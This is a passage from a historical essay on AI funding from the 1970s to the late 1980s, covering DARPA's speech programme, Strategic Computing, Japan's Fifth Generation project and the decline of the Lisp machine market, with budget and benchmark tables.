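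Work on Shakey ended in 1972. Lighthill's criticism of robots was published in early 1973, so it cannot have ended the project, although it may have made a successor harder to fund. The Defense Department responded to his report by setting up a panel, called the American Study Group, to assess DARPA's AI programme. The panel included some of the field's leading researchers and raised some of the same questions as Lighthill.

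The effect of the two reviews is disputed. The National Research Council, relying on the sociologist James Fleck, holds that they shifted DARPA's money from robotics to mission-oriented research, which a funder can justify by its use for a stated task. Saul Amarel, an AI researcher at Rutgers University, maintained that Lighthill's report "didn't affect this country". The dates suggest a modest effect, because by 1973 ARPA had already reviewed its projects for military value and put AI on a separate budget line, and the Shakey project had ended. The panel probably strengthened a policy that DARPA had already adopted, much as ALPAC had done for machine translation.

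### Heilmeier's questions

George Heilmeier read the panel's work while he was an assistant director in the Pentagon's research office, responsible for electronics, physical sciences and computers. He went on to run DARPA from late 1974 to the end of 1977. He had previously worked on flat-panel displays at the electronics company RCA, where he invented a liquid crystal display. In *Dr. George Heilmeier* (2007), an interview for DARPA's own history, he said that some earlier directors had stopped reading the orders that released money to projects, although each order needed their signature. Heilmeier read them all and sent back comments.

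He also expected every proposal to answer a standard set of questions, which he called the "Catechism":

- What are you trying to do, in plain language?
- How do people do it today, and where does that fall short?
- What is new in your approach, and why should it work?
- If it works, what difference will it make to national security?
- What are the risks, and how will you reduce them?
- How much will it cost, and how long will it take?
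- What are the midterm and final exams?

These are reasonable questions, but they suit some kinds of research much better than others. An engineer with a new radar could answer all of them. A researcher studying how a computer should represent common sense could explain the aim and the novelty, but would struggle to name a military benefit or design a final test of success. Earlier directors had required only an important problem and a good researcher.

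Heilmeier recalled a visitor from a university who told him that his job was to deliver the money and not to ask for results. He was speaking thirty years later and did not name the university or the subject, so the story is weak evidence about AI in particular. It does resemble the arrangement that McCarthy had described with approval at Stanford. Heilmeier's policy was that DARPA should fund good ideas wherever they came from, and not universities as such. He could not remember how many projects had failed his questions, and thought it more important that many had changed in response.

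Heilmeier was short of money himself and said he had to fight for every dollar. Congress wanted to reduce defence spending, and some members preferred to move money from research, which would take years to pay off, to weapons systems that needed more funds. The priorities Heilmeier presented to the Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, included aircraft that radar could hardly detect, better detection of submarines, high-energy lasers, and ways to predict when an armoured vehicle would break down. They also included a command-and-control system that would adapt to its commander, so he still had a use for computing research that led towards such a system.

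Later accounts disagree about how hostile Heilmeier was to AI. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* presents his DARPA as the first prominent example of a narrow view of what was useful to the armed services. It contrasts him with IPTO's early directors, who, according to the historians Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill, wanted to contribute to the country, including its military. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, treats him more kindly, as a mediator who tried to keep AI both research-oriented and capable of applications. Newell, whose university had a great deal at stake, talked in his interview with Norberg about Heilmeier's attempts to cut back AI, especially speech recognition.

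### Speech Understanding Research

Speech Understanding Research, the programme Newell had in mind, was the largest American attempt of the decade to build a working AI system. Roberts began it in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee under John Pierce, the chairman of ALPAC. According to Roberts, Pierce said a computer could never understand human speech. In a letter published in 1969, Pierce had described people who believed otherwise as mad scientists and untrustworthy engineers.

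Roberts wanted a system that could understand anyone, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, persuaded him to accept a more modest target:

- a vocabulary of 1,000 words
- a limited number of speakers
- a quiet room
- a single, restricted subject.

He committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to follow it with another five-year project. The yearly amount, not adjusted for inflation, was about four times the yearly share of Project MAC's funding that Minsky's AI group had received in the 1960s. The main contractors were Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Bolt Beranek and Newman, and the System Development Corporation, a computing company that grew out of RAND.

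The aim was to understand continuous speech, in which the speaker does not pause between words. A program therefore has to decide where each word begins and ends as well as which word it is, and one mistake can spoil the rest of the sentence. Most of the teams hoped that knowledge of grammar and the topic would help correct poor guesses about sounds.

Carnegie's Hearsay had separate modules for different kinds of knowledge. One might propose a word that fitted the sounds, while another checked whether that word made grammatical sense. The modules exchanged guesses through a database called a blackboard, so a confident guess about one part of a sentence could help with an uncertain part. AI researchers later used this design for many other problems. Bolt, Beranek and Newman built HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"). SRI and the System Development Corporation developed another system together but never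 tested it.

Harpy, also from Carnegie, was simpler and more successful. It stored every sentence its grammar allowed as a path through one large network of speech sounds. As it processed a recording, it kept only the paths that matched best so far, so it did not have to search every possible sentence. Its predecessor at Carnegie, Dragon, had used hidden Markov models, the statistical method that later speech recognisers relied on.

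The teams demonstrated their systems in 1976. Harpy, which had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, is usually reported to have understood about 95% of the test sentences from five speakers, against a target of 90%. A sentence counted as correct if the program got the meaning right, even if it misheard a word. On these figures, Harpy did what Roberts's advisers had asked for, and the National Research Council accepts that it may have exceeded the target.

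Some of DARPA's managers were unconvinced, because nobody had settled the details of the tests when the programme began. Vocabulary size alone is a poor measure of how hard a task is. A 1,000-word vocabulary allows 1,000<sup>5</sup>, or a million billion, five-word sentences if any word can follow any other, but only 30<sup>5</sup>, or about 24 million, if the grammar allows 30 words at each point. Harpy depended on a restrictive grammar, so someone could reasonably accept its score and still doubt that it was close to understanding ordinary speech.

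DARPA refused to pay for the second five years. Licklider, who had returned to IPTO for part of this period, thought the programme had met its main objectives but had not produced a device impressive enough to save it. He added that many people considered speech understanding ahead of its time. Mark Stefik, an AI researcher, concluded in 1985 that it was dangerous to impose short-term goals on an immature field. The two explanations are compatible. A five-year target had helped to win the money, but it also gave DARPA a natural point to stop.

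The common account that DARPA cancelled a $3 million-a-year contract with Carnegie in 1974 is wrong. The $3 million was the yearly cost of the whole programme, which Carnegie shared with several other contractors. DARPA funded the programme for its full five years but did not fund the continuation researchers had expected. Heilmeier became director in late 1974, which may explain why that decision is misdated to that year.

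DARPA did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984, although IBM and other companies continued to work on it. In the meantime, Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research persuaded Robert Kahn, who ran IPTO from 1979, to pay for a study of what the programme had achieved and where it had failed. When DARPA resumed funding, its managers agreed on the tests with the researchers in advance and held them every year. Successful techniques then spread quickly between groups, though some critics thought the annual tests discouraged more unusual approaches.

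### How much money AI lost

Recollections from people in the field suggest that DARPA cut much more than one speech programme. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who was a graduate student at Stanford in the 1970s, remembered hearing that DARPA meant to teach some researchers a lesson by cutting their contracts from $2 million a year to almost nothing. His account appears in Daniel Crevier's *AI* (1993), a history based heavily on interviews. The National Research Council, however, concluded that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much".

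Neither account is based on a published series of yearly budgets. The National Research Council's tables of federal AI funding start in 1984, and its chapter on AI drew mainly on published histories and interviews with leaders of AI research centres, with little use of agency records. That is a weakness, but it also makes the finding harder to dismiss, because laboratory leaders had every reason to mention any large cut they had suffered. Moravec's memory is good evidence of the mood, and perhaps of a threat, but it does not establish how much money any laboratory lost.

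Inflation may explain part of the difference. American consumer prices rose by about two-thirds between 1974 and 1980, so a laboratory whose grant stayed the same in dollars would have lost around 40% of its purchasing power. Falling computer prices made up for some of this, but salaries were also a large expense, so even a nearly flat budget could have forced a director to lay people off.

Money also moved between projects within the same institution. SRI lost funding for its robot, Shakey, in 1972, but by then it was already a major contractor in the speech programme. Someone who had built Shakey and someone who worked on speech could have given opposite but accurate accounts of those years at SRI. Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that any slowdown at DARPA hurt most at a few famous laboratories, whose members were also the most likely to write memoirs and give keynote speeches.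 Many AI researchers worked elsewhere and had never had a large DARPA contract to lose, and the field's main American membership group grew quickly throughout the decade.

The clearest loss is the second phase of Speech Understanding Research, which would have been worth $15 million over five years if DARPA had continued funding at the same rate. Robotics also lost money, though the amount is unknown. The loss to undirected research, which has no stated use, is the hardest to assess because a laboratory could keep its grant and still have to drop a project that did not fit the new terms.

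Researchers with a definite task did better. DENDRAL, the chemistry program that Lighthill had admired, received money from both NASA and DARPA. Its successor at Stanford, MYCIN, helped doctors identify blood infections, and work on it continued from 1972 to 1980, through nearly all of the supposed winter. MYCIN kept its medical rules separate from the program that reasoned with them, so others could reuse that program for different subjects. Companies began selling products based on this idea in the 1980s.

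## DARPA's Strategic Computing programme and its retreat after 1987

Between 1983 and 1993, DARPA spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing, a programme to build machines that could see, understand speech and help make military decisions. This was on top of its ordinary computer research budget. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) gives the fullest account of how the programme got its money and how DARPA moved that money away from AI. The agency commissioned the history but stopped paying before it was finished. DARPA never gave Roland and Shiman full access to its files, so they relied partly on papers that former employees had kept in attics and garages.

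### Japan's project and the American answer

Robert Kahn became director of IPTO in 1979 and wanted to rebuild its basic research. George Heilmeier had kept the office's total budget roughly flat in the mid-1970s, and the share spent on basic research had fallen from about 60% to about 40% by 1980. Kahn took the job on condition that the budget would grow, and by 1982 it had reached $82 million. He wanted much more because he believed computer chips, AI and parallel computers, which use many processors at once, were all close to major advances.

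In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers, which were meant to reason and understand human language. The first four generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. The United States was still ahead of Japan in almost every area of computing, but Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips within a decade.

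Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who had led work on DENDRAL, campaigned for a national response to Japan on the scale of the space shuttle programme. As Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM, he warned that Japan could overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Feigenbaum also had a commercial interest, since IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, two companies he had co-founded, later won Strategic Computing contracts.

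Robert Cooper, who became DARPA's director in 1981, did not consider the Japanese project a major threat. According to Roland and Shiman, he thought its main purpose was machine translation, but he saw that it could help him get money from Congress. The timing was good, because the Reagan administration was rapidly increasing defence spending. (Britain's Alvey programme and the European ESPRIT programme also responded to Japan.)

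Cooper and Kahn disagreed about what to promise. Kahn argued that useful products would follow if DARPA supported good research, but that nobody could say in advance what they would be. He compared the work to Lewis and Clark's expedition across North America, which would have been unnecessary if they had known what they would find. Cooper thought Congress would pay only for specific military products with dates attached. In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital for an operation, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a chip-design specialist who had just joined DARPA from Xerox, rewrite the plan. The new version promised a demonstration for each of the armed services:

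- The army would get an autonomous land vehicle that could drive 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report what it saw.
- The air force would get a pilot's associate, which would monitor the aircraft, assess threats and suggest tactics.
- The navy would get a battle management system to keep track of friendly and enemy forces, propose plans and simulate their results.

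Conway's version proposed about $600 million for the first phase, starting with $50 million in the first year and levelling off at $150 million a year. About 60% of the programme's money was for industry. Cooper believed that too much university research ended in reports that nobody used, and he wanted companies to turn it into products. The National Research Council counted 30 main contractors working on software or AI, more than 20 of them established defence companies. Universities gained as well, because DARPA did not have to take the money from their existing grants.

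### Faster computers for existing methods

DARPA drew the programme as a pyramid. Better chips at the bottom would make parallel computers possible, these would run more powerful AI programs, and the programs would control the military systems at the top. DARPA reasoned that AI researchers already had roughly the right methods but had been running them on computers that were far too slow. One estimate put the human brain at 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations a second, fifty billion times the roughly 20 million that a computer of the late 1970s could perform.

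The plan estimated how much each demonstration would need.

| Component | Typical in 1983 | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Land vehicle: rules in the expert system | 2,000 | 6,500 |
| Land vehicle: rules applied per second | 50–100 | 7,000 |
| Land vehicle: instructions per second for vision | 30–40 million | 10–100 billion |
| Naval battle management: rules in the expert system | 2,000 | 20,000 |

Vision therefore needed a computer at least 250 and possibly 3,000 times faster than those available, and small enough to fit inside the vehicle.

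Computing speed was only part of the difficulty. A vision program has to distinguish road from shadows and ditches, and if its rule for doing so is wrong, a faster computer won't correct the mistake. In 1972, Lighthill had similarly doubted that better hardware would make general search methods work.

Another problem was that DARPA started the demonstrations at the same time as the research that was supposed to make them possible. In August 1984 it hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build the land vehicle, but most of the laboratories working on vision did not get their contracts until 1985, and three not until 1986. Martin Marietta had to give its first demonstration in May 1985, so it bought standard computers and used whatever software it could get working in time.

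### The autonomous land vehicle

The vehicle was a white fibreglass box on eight wheels, about three metres high, with its sensors behind a large opening at the front. A video camera photographed the road ahead. One program found the edges of the road and calculated a line of points along its centre, another plotted a path through the points, and a third steered. If the vision program failed, the vehicle could still drive a short distance by estimating its position from its speed and direction.

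In its first demonstration, DARPA's autonomous vehicle covered 1,016 metres of paved road in 1,060 seconds, slower than walking pace. It used vision for 870 metres of the distance. Even so, DARPA said it was 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle.

The engineers found that the vision system's performance changed from day to day. In autumn the low sun glittered on polished pebbles in the road surface and disrupted the program. Shadows, fresh asphalt and mud from other vehicles also caused trouble. No single method of finding the road worked everywhere. One assumed the ground was flat and failed on hills. Its replacement handled hills but not bends, and a further version handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

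DARPA also kept adding demonstrations, partly because the vehicle was the programme's main attraction for Congress and the press, so Martin Marietta concentrated on whatever the next test required. University researchers were supposed to try out their programs on the vehicle, but it was usually in use for rehearsals.

By 1987 DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle worked much better. That summer it drove across open country on a route it had planned from a digital map, avoiding gullies, bushes and rocks, which no autonomous vehicle had done before. In November it averaged 14 km/h on a road, reached the required 20 km/h and steered around plastic dustbins. The next day, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers met to review the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon called it "too much demo-driven" and said much of the effort went into finding existing techniques to put together for a show. DARPA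 soon dropped the remaining targets and ended development.

The plan was to keep the vehicle as a shared test bed, but that would have cost $3–4 million a year, and few researchers wanted to use it. The army had never asked for a robot vehicle, and one officer complained that it was huge, slow and painted white, and would be an easy target. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, a few days after Clinton Kelly, the manager who had championed it, left the agency. The first phase had cost a little over $13 million, a small part of the programme's total.

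The Autonomous Land Vehicle met its targets for 1987, though it was still far from the cross-country scout in the original plan. It lost its funding because it was expensive, had no military customer and did little for the researchers it was supposed to benefit. Drew McDermott's worst case in 1984 had instead been that Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles did not work.

### Navlab and the other demonstrations

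Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, had expected the public demonstrations to crowd out experiments. In 1985 he supported a proposal from Carnegie Mellon to turn Chevrolet vans into mobile laboratories, with the first two to cost less than $1.2 million. Budget cuts reduced the order to one van, called Navlab, which was running tests by early 1986. It carried computers, sensors and several graduate students, and at first moved at ten centimetres a second. Because the project had no public targets to meet, the researchers could try methods that might fail.

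Navlab outlasted the larger vehicle. Its successor, an army truck that used a neural network, reached 62 miles per hour (100 km/h) on a highway, and Carnegie Mellon had five Navlab vehicles by 1995. From 1991 DARPA also started new projects on unmanned ground vehicles, this time with money from the army.

The navy's system was the most successful of the three original demonstrations. DARPA set up a test room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii and supplied it with the same data the fleet's staff received. Naval officers used each version and asked for changes. By 1987 one of its expert systems, which monitored the condition of ships and helped assign them to tasks, could do in 90 minutes what had taken the staff about 15 hours.

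In March 1988 a team led by Lockheed on the pilot's associate project gave an impressive demonstration of several expert systems working together. DARPA then told the air force to stop experimenting and produce something it could install in an existing aircraft. A presidential commission had recently urged the agency to build more prototypes for the armed services, and Congress wanted results. Lockheed's engineers switched to a more conservative design. Officials called the final 1992 version an unqualified success, but Carl Lizza, an air force scientist on the project, considered it a failure. No such system was in regular use by the end of the decade.

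### Rising totals and the first cuts

The National Research Council gives figures for federal spending on AI research from 1984 to 1988, shown here in millions of dollars.

| Year | Total with Strategic Computing | Total without it | DARPA basic research | Civilian agencies' basic research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 105.6 | 56.6 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| 1985 | 157.1 | 94.1 | 34.1 | 16.5 |
| 1986 | 252.0 | 136.0 | 41.0 | 23.5 |
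| 1987 | 257.0 | 165.0 | 44.0 | 26.5 |
| 1988 | 274.0 | 159.0 | 36.0 | 35.0 |

Total federal funding in 1988 was more than two and a half times what it had been in 1984. DARPA's funding for basic research fell by $8 million in the last year of that period, but civilian agencies such as the National Science Foundation increased theirs by slightly more.

The totals probably exaggerate how much money AI researchers received. The 1986 figure includes $116 million for Strategic Computing, which matches the programme's entire allocation that year in Roland and Shiman's account. Only $19.8 million of this went to its AI research projects. Most of the rest paid for the military demonstrations, parallel computers, chips and equipment, and Congress had reserved $12 million for a new computing centre at Syracuse University.

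The programme was also well short of its planned budget. In December 1985 President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit. Reagan exempted military pay and his missile-defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, so the rest of the Defense Department had to cut more. The combined 1986 budget of DARPA's computing offices fell from $244.5 million in January of that year to $169.4 million by July. The administration had asked for $142 million for Strategic Computing in 1986, but after the cuts and the Syracuse grant DARPA had $104 million to spend on it.

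Cooper and Kahn had left in 1985, and the new leadership had other interests. James Tegnalia, the acting director and later deputy director, preferred weapons to computers and repeatedly took money from the computing budget for projects such as anti-tank research. DARPA also spent $100 million in 1987 on an aircraft meant to fly at the edge of space. Parallel computing lost the most funding in these years, though the missile-defence programme replaced some of that money. But spending on AI research within Strategic Computing rose to $22.9 million in 1987.

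### Jacob Schwartz's choices

AI became a particular target after late 1987, when Jacob Schwartz took over the DARPA computing office that had replaced IPTO the year before. Schwartz was a New York University mathematician who had worked on programming languages and parallel computers. He compared Strategic Computing to a swimmer who picks a destination and struggles towards it against the current. He thought DARPA should behave more like a surfer and wait for a wave, because its budget was tiny next to the computer industry's. An IBM executive had told him that the company needed to spend a billion dollars a year just to keep up with the Japanese in large computers.

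Schwartz believed that AI was possible in principle, but he thought that computers were still too slow and that existing methods stopped working on larger problems. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon and argued that more money would not help until somebody had a better idea.

Schwartz visited laboratories and asked researchers to justify their grants. At Carnegie Mellon, Allen Newell and Raj Reddy spent half an hour presenting measurements of their progress in speech, language and autonomous driving. Schwartz replied that he "didn't see any new ideas" and wrote an unfavourable review. Feigenbaum, whose field suffered badly, still thought Schwartz had treated him fairly.

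The office spent $47 million on AI and robotics in 1987, counting both Strategic Computing and its ordinary research budget, but less than $31 million in 1989, a cut of about a third. Funding for expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990. Schwartz did increase funding for speech recognition, which was making measurable progress, and for Navlab, despite his review of Carnegie Mellon. By 1987 the university's speech system could recognise 1,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker with 95% accuracy, whereas Harpy had been tested on only five speakers. While cutting the kind of AI that had dominated the field since the 1950s, Schwartz also funded some of the alternatives, starting programmes in neural networks and machine learning.

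Most of the money Schwartz could move went to parallel computing. He had a personal stake in the field, having helped to design a parallel computer at New York University, but the results supported his choice. The best-known machine in the programme, Thinking Machines' Connection Machine, had about 65,000 simple processors, and by 1988 its second version could perform 2–10 billion calculations a second on large problems. DARPA had hoped that such machines would lead to intelligent programs. Speech recognition benefited from the extra power, but computer vision remained far below human performance, and the attempt to build a general-purpose expert-system tool failed.

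This is strong evidence against the programme's original assumption that existing methods mainly needed faster hardware. It is weaker evidence about what hardware could do in the long run, because even ten billion calculations a second was only a hundred-millionth of the estimate for the brain. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of the goals were premature.

### Strategic Computing disappears

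Robert Simpson, one of DARPA's AI managers, fought the cuts. He listed more than 80 AI systems that were in use or in prototype, and said he could fund the field for ten years for the price of one bomber. Craig Fields, a senior DARPA official who had at first pressed Schwartz to cut more, was eventually persuaded. He became the agency's director in 1989 and restored much of the basic AI budget for 1991.

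Strategic Computing's budget peaked at $132 million in 1988 and had dropped below $100 million by 1990. DARPA published no annual reports on the programme after 1988. In 1989 Stephen Squires, who ran the parallel-computing work, wrote a plan for a second phase that put machine intelligence under software instead of treating it as a separate area of research. DARPA never released the plan. Squires's projects became the core of a new federal programme in high-performance computing, which the White House and Congress supported. The new programme replaced the goal of intelligent machines with "grand challenges" such as weather prediction, which needed enormous amounts of calculation. The last budget line for Strategic Computing disappeared in 1993.

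The National Research Council's yearly totals stop in 1988, so it is hard to say how much funding AI lost overall in the 1990s. The clearest sign of a long decline is that DARPA's information sciences budget, which included its basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, or by about 45% after inflation. However, that budget also covered other subjects, such as microelectronics. Applied work continued elsewhere in the agency, including a programme in intelligent systems and software that received about $60 million in 1995. DARPA was still a large supporter of AI, but it increasingly funded AI as part of other systems.

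### The end of the Fifth Generation

Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had helped Cooper win his budget, presented its final results in 1992. Kahn had warned ten years earlier that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. The Japanese government ultimately spent about $400 million on the project, less than half the cost of Strategic Computing.

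The Japanese researchers had based their work on logic programming, the approach behind Edinburgh Prolog. An ordinary Prolog program tries one rule at a time and goes back to try another if the first fails. The researchers wanted hundreds of processors to work on a problem together, so they designed a new language, KL1, in which a program commits to one applicable rule and does not go back. This made parallel work easier, but programmers lost the automatic search that had made Prolog attractive and had to write their own when they needed it.

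The hardware largely worked. The biggest machine had 512 processors, and the fastest could perform more than 100 million logical steps a second, the speed Kahn had wanted from an American logic machine by 1990. Researchers used the project's software for legal reasoning, genetic analysis and chip design, and they settled some open problems in algebra with its theorem prover. But nobody had built a computer that could converse freely or reason about everyday life, and companies saw little reason to buy special machines when ordinary ones were improving quickly. The ministry gave the software away and paid for two more years of work, partly to make it run on standard computers.

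In McDermott's worst case, the Japanese government would abandon computing as soon as the Fifth Generation project failed. Instead, the ministry started another ten-year project in 1992, called Real World Computing, which included research on neural networks.

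## The collapse of the Lisp machine market

Lisp machines were workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the language American researchers used for most of their AI programs. They were expensive, but in the early 1980s nothing else ran large Lisp programs as well. Product sales at Symbolics, the leading maker, fell from $101.6 million in its 1986 financial year to $55.6 million two years later. By then an ordinary workstation could run Lisp about as fast for roughly half the price.

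### What the special hardware did

At many American AI laboratories in the 1970s, researchers shared a PDP-10, also called the DEC-10. Lisp stores nearly everything as lists, and each link in a list needs two addresses, one for the item and one for the next link. The PDP-10 held both in one 36-bit word, so each address had 18 bits. That allowed 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, addresses, which limited a program and its data to about 1.2 megabytes in total. Large expert systems needed more, and everyone logged in competed for the same processor.

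Tom Knight began work at MIT in 1974 on a replacement for shared computers, according to *Symbolics, Inc*, a student case study by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues that draws on interviews with the company's founders. He and Richard Greenblatt wanted each programmer to have their own computer. Symbolics's later machines used 28-bit addresses, enough for 268 million words, and moved data between memory and disk automatically.

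Lisp also lets a variable hold a number at one moment and a list at the next, so the computer has to check what type of value it has. To add two values, an ordinary computer had to look up the type of each, confirm both were numbers, choose the right kind of addition and then add them. A Lisp machine stored a few extra bits, called a tag, with every value to record its type. As Ragharan and Galant (1992) explain in *Analysis of a Benchmark Suite to Evaluate Mixed Numeric and Symbolic Processing*, a NASA report, the Symbolics hardware checked types while it carried out the instruction, so the check took almost no extra time. The check also caught many programming errors as soon as they occurred.

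Spare bits could also save memory. With longer addresses, a link in a list took two words instead of one. But if the next item was in the next word of memory, a Lisp machine could record that in two spare bits and leave out the second address. A list of 1,000 items then took about 1,000 words instead of 2,000.

The hardware also helped with automatic memory management. Lisp programs constantly create and abandon lists. A garbage collector follows every address the program can still reach and frees the rest of the memory, which caused noticeable pauses on most systems. Tags made garbage collection easier by showing which words were addresses and which were numbers. David Moon of Symbolics wrote a collector that avoided most of the long searches by concentrating on recently created objects, most of which soon become useless.

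### The makers and their customers

Russell Noftsker, a former manager of MIT's AI laboratory, founded Symbolics in 1980 with 20 others, most of them from the laboratory. Greenblatt, who had wanted to do without outside investors, started a rival company, Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI). In *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, Symbolics co-founder Weinreb called doing without investors totally unrealistic for a hardware company. Xerox sold Lisp workstations developed at its Palo Alto research centre, and Texas Instruments entered the market in 1984.

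Lisp machines could cost as much as a house. A 1985 sales quote posted in *Christmas Special* (jjwiseman, 2005) offered a Symbolics 3675 for $129,900 after a seasonal discount of $55,500. Most buyers were research laboratories and companies developing expert systems, and many of them used government money. DARPA and the National Institutes of Health, for example, paid for most of the computers at Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory, though manufacturers donated some. Noftsker recalled that researchers with contracts from Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative bought many Symbolics machines.

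These customers cared more about what a machine could do than what it cost, but there were few of them. Harvey Newquist, who edited a newsletter on the AI industry, estimated that there were about 7,000 Lisp machines in the world in 1988, and suspected that there were even fewer experienced Lisp programmers.

### How ordinary workstations caught up

The small market for Lisp machines made it hard to keep improving their hardware. Symbolics had to pay for the design of its own processors out of sales of a few thousand machines at most. Sun Microsystems, which made general-purpose workstations, bought processors from Motorola, which could spread its costs over sales to Apple and many other companies. Sun's revenue almost tripled to $115 million in the year to June 1985, according to *Sun Microsystems Announces Its Newest Family Of Workstations*.

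Symbolics built its first 3600-series processors from standard chips and later reduced the processor to a single board. It did not announce a single-chip version, called Ivory, until 1988, when Sun had already been selling workstations with single-chip processors for years. Even Withington, who worked for Symbolics and was defending the idea of a Lisp machine, conceded in *The Lisp Machine* (1991) that such machines always lagged a few generations behind the best mass-market hardware.

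Better compilers, which translate Lisp into a processor's own instructions, removed much of Lisp machines' remaining advantage. Lucid and Franz sold Lisp compilers for Sun workstations. Researchers also studied running Lisp on RISC processors, which have a small set of simple, fast instructions. In *LISP on a Reduced-Instruction-Set-Processor*, Steenkiste and Hennessy adapted a Lisp compiler for one at Stanford and measured how a set of programs used the processor.

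Compilers could handle tags efficiently without special hardware. One method stores a whole number multiplied by four, which leaves the last two bits as zeros, and uses other values of those bits to mark addresses. The number 5 becomes 20 and 7 becomes 28. Their sum, 48, is the correct code for 12, so the computer can add them without removing the tags, though it still has to check that both values are numbers. Sun's RISC processor, introduced in 1987, had instructions that did this check and the addition together, which gave a general-purpose chip a small part of the hardware support that distinguished Lisp machines.

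Many customers also wanted AI programs to run on computers they already owned. A bank might buy one Lisp machine to develop an expert system, but would not put one on every clerk's desk. Its records were on IBM or DEC computers, and Noftsker admitted that a well-written database ran faster on a DEC VAX than on a Symbolics machine. Symbolics sold its admired software only with its hardware, and according to Graylin and colleagues, it did not fully switch to selling software until 1993.

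The manufacturers tried to adapt with new products. According to a May 1988 article by Glenn Zorpette in the engineering newspaper *The Institute*, which Horton (1988) copied into the online discussion group message *Re: Symbolics stock*, Texas Instruments was selling an Apple Macintosh fitted with a Lisp chip on a board for $15,000–25,000. This combination was about two and a half times as fast as the $40,000 machine the company had introduced in 1984. Symbolics was planning a similar board.

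### Lisp speed per dollar

Richard Acuff of the Knowledge Systems Laboratory, or KSL, tested 22 Lisp systems between October 1987 and January 1989. He used two research programs of roughly 10,000 lines each that people in the laboratory ran every day. SOAR, a general problem solver, put the numbered tiles of a sliding puzzle in order. BB1, which used a blackboard like Hearsay's, added, read and deleted items. The table gives the times in seconds for five of the systems, including the time to compile each program.

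| System | SOAR, running | BB1, running | SOAR, compiling | BB1, compiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics 3645 | 193 | 111 | 252 | 257 |
| Sun-3/60 | 187 | 73 | 569 | 551 |
| Sun-4/260 | 58 | 56 | 307 | 324 |
| Texas Instruments Explorer II | 94 | 27 | 132 | 89 |
| Xerox 1186 | 1,519 | 559 | 1,800 | 1,927 |

The nearest Symbolics model for a price comparison is the 3650, which is newer than the 3645 in the test. Its announcement, now at the Computer History Museum, lists it at $65,900 with 4 megabytes of memory and a 386-megabyte disk. Sun Microsystems' US price list (1988) shows that a Sun-3/60 with 4 megabytes of memory and a 141-megabyte disk cost $13,950 in December 1988. The Sun in Acuff's test had 24 megabytes of memory, which added $17,000, and the Lisp software cost another $4,000, for a total of $34,950.

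Multiplying price by running time gives a simple measure of value, where lower is better:

- For SOAR, the Symbolics figure is 65,900 × 193, or 12.7 million, and the Sun figure is 34,950 × 187, or 6.5 million. The Sun was 1.9 times better value.
- For BB1, the figures are 7.3 million and 2.6 million, so the Sun was 2.9 times better value.

Sun's Lisp needed only 8 megabytes of memory, and a Sun with that much would have cost $21,350. If the programs had run equally fast with less memory, the Sun's advantage would have been 3.2 times for SOAR and 4.7 times for BB1. However, Symbolics's price dates from before 1988, and in that year Zorpette said only that the 3650 cost more than $50,000. At exactly $50,000, the advantage of the 24-megabyte Sun falls to 1.5 times for SOAR and 2.2 times for BB1. The 3650 may also have been somewhat faster than the 3645, but at its announced price it would have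 had to finish SOAR in 99 seconds, about half the 3645's time, to match the Sun.

Sun's faster workstations further weakened the market for Lisp machines. Dow Jones News Service's *Sun Microsystems Introduces Sun-4 Series Of Workstations* (1987) gives a starting price of $39,900 for the Sun-4/260 with 8 megabytes of memory. The Sun-4/260 that Acuff tested had 32 megabytes and ran SOAR more than three times as fast as the Symbolics.

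In Acuff's tests, compiler safety checks did little to slow the Sun-3/60, an ordinary computer. The BB1 program took 73 seconds with the normal settings and 76 with the compiler set for maximum safety. These results give little support to a possible defense of Lisp machines, that ordinary computers were fast because their compilers left out safety checks.

Some of the test results also favoured special hardware. The Explorer II, which had a Lisp processor on a single chip, ran BB1 twice as fast as the Sun-4. The Symbolics compiled both programs in less than half the time the Sun-3/60 needed, which matters to someone who changes a program many times a day. Acuff warned readers not to underestimate the programming environment. On a Symbolics machine, a programmer could stop a running program, correct it and let it continue. Noftsker claimed that this and other tools made people ten times as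 productive as they were on a VAX. If that had been true for most customers, the machine would soon have repaid an extra $31,000. But Noftsker was selling the machines, and the gain came only after a programmer had learned many unfamiliar commands.

### Symbolics's losses and the bankruptcies

Graylin and colleagues give Symbolics's revenue for three financial years, shown here in millions of dollars.

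| Financial year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 101.6 | 12.6 | 114.2 |
| 1987 | 82.1 | 21.6 | 103.7 |
| 1988 | 55.6 | 25.5 | 81.1 |

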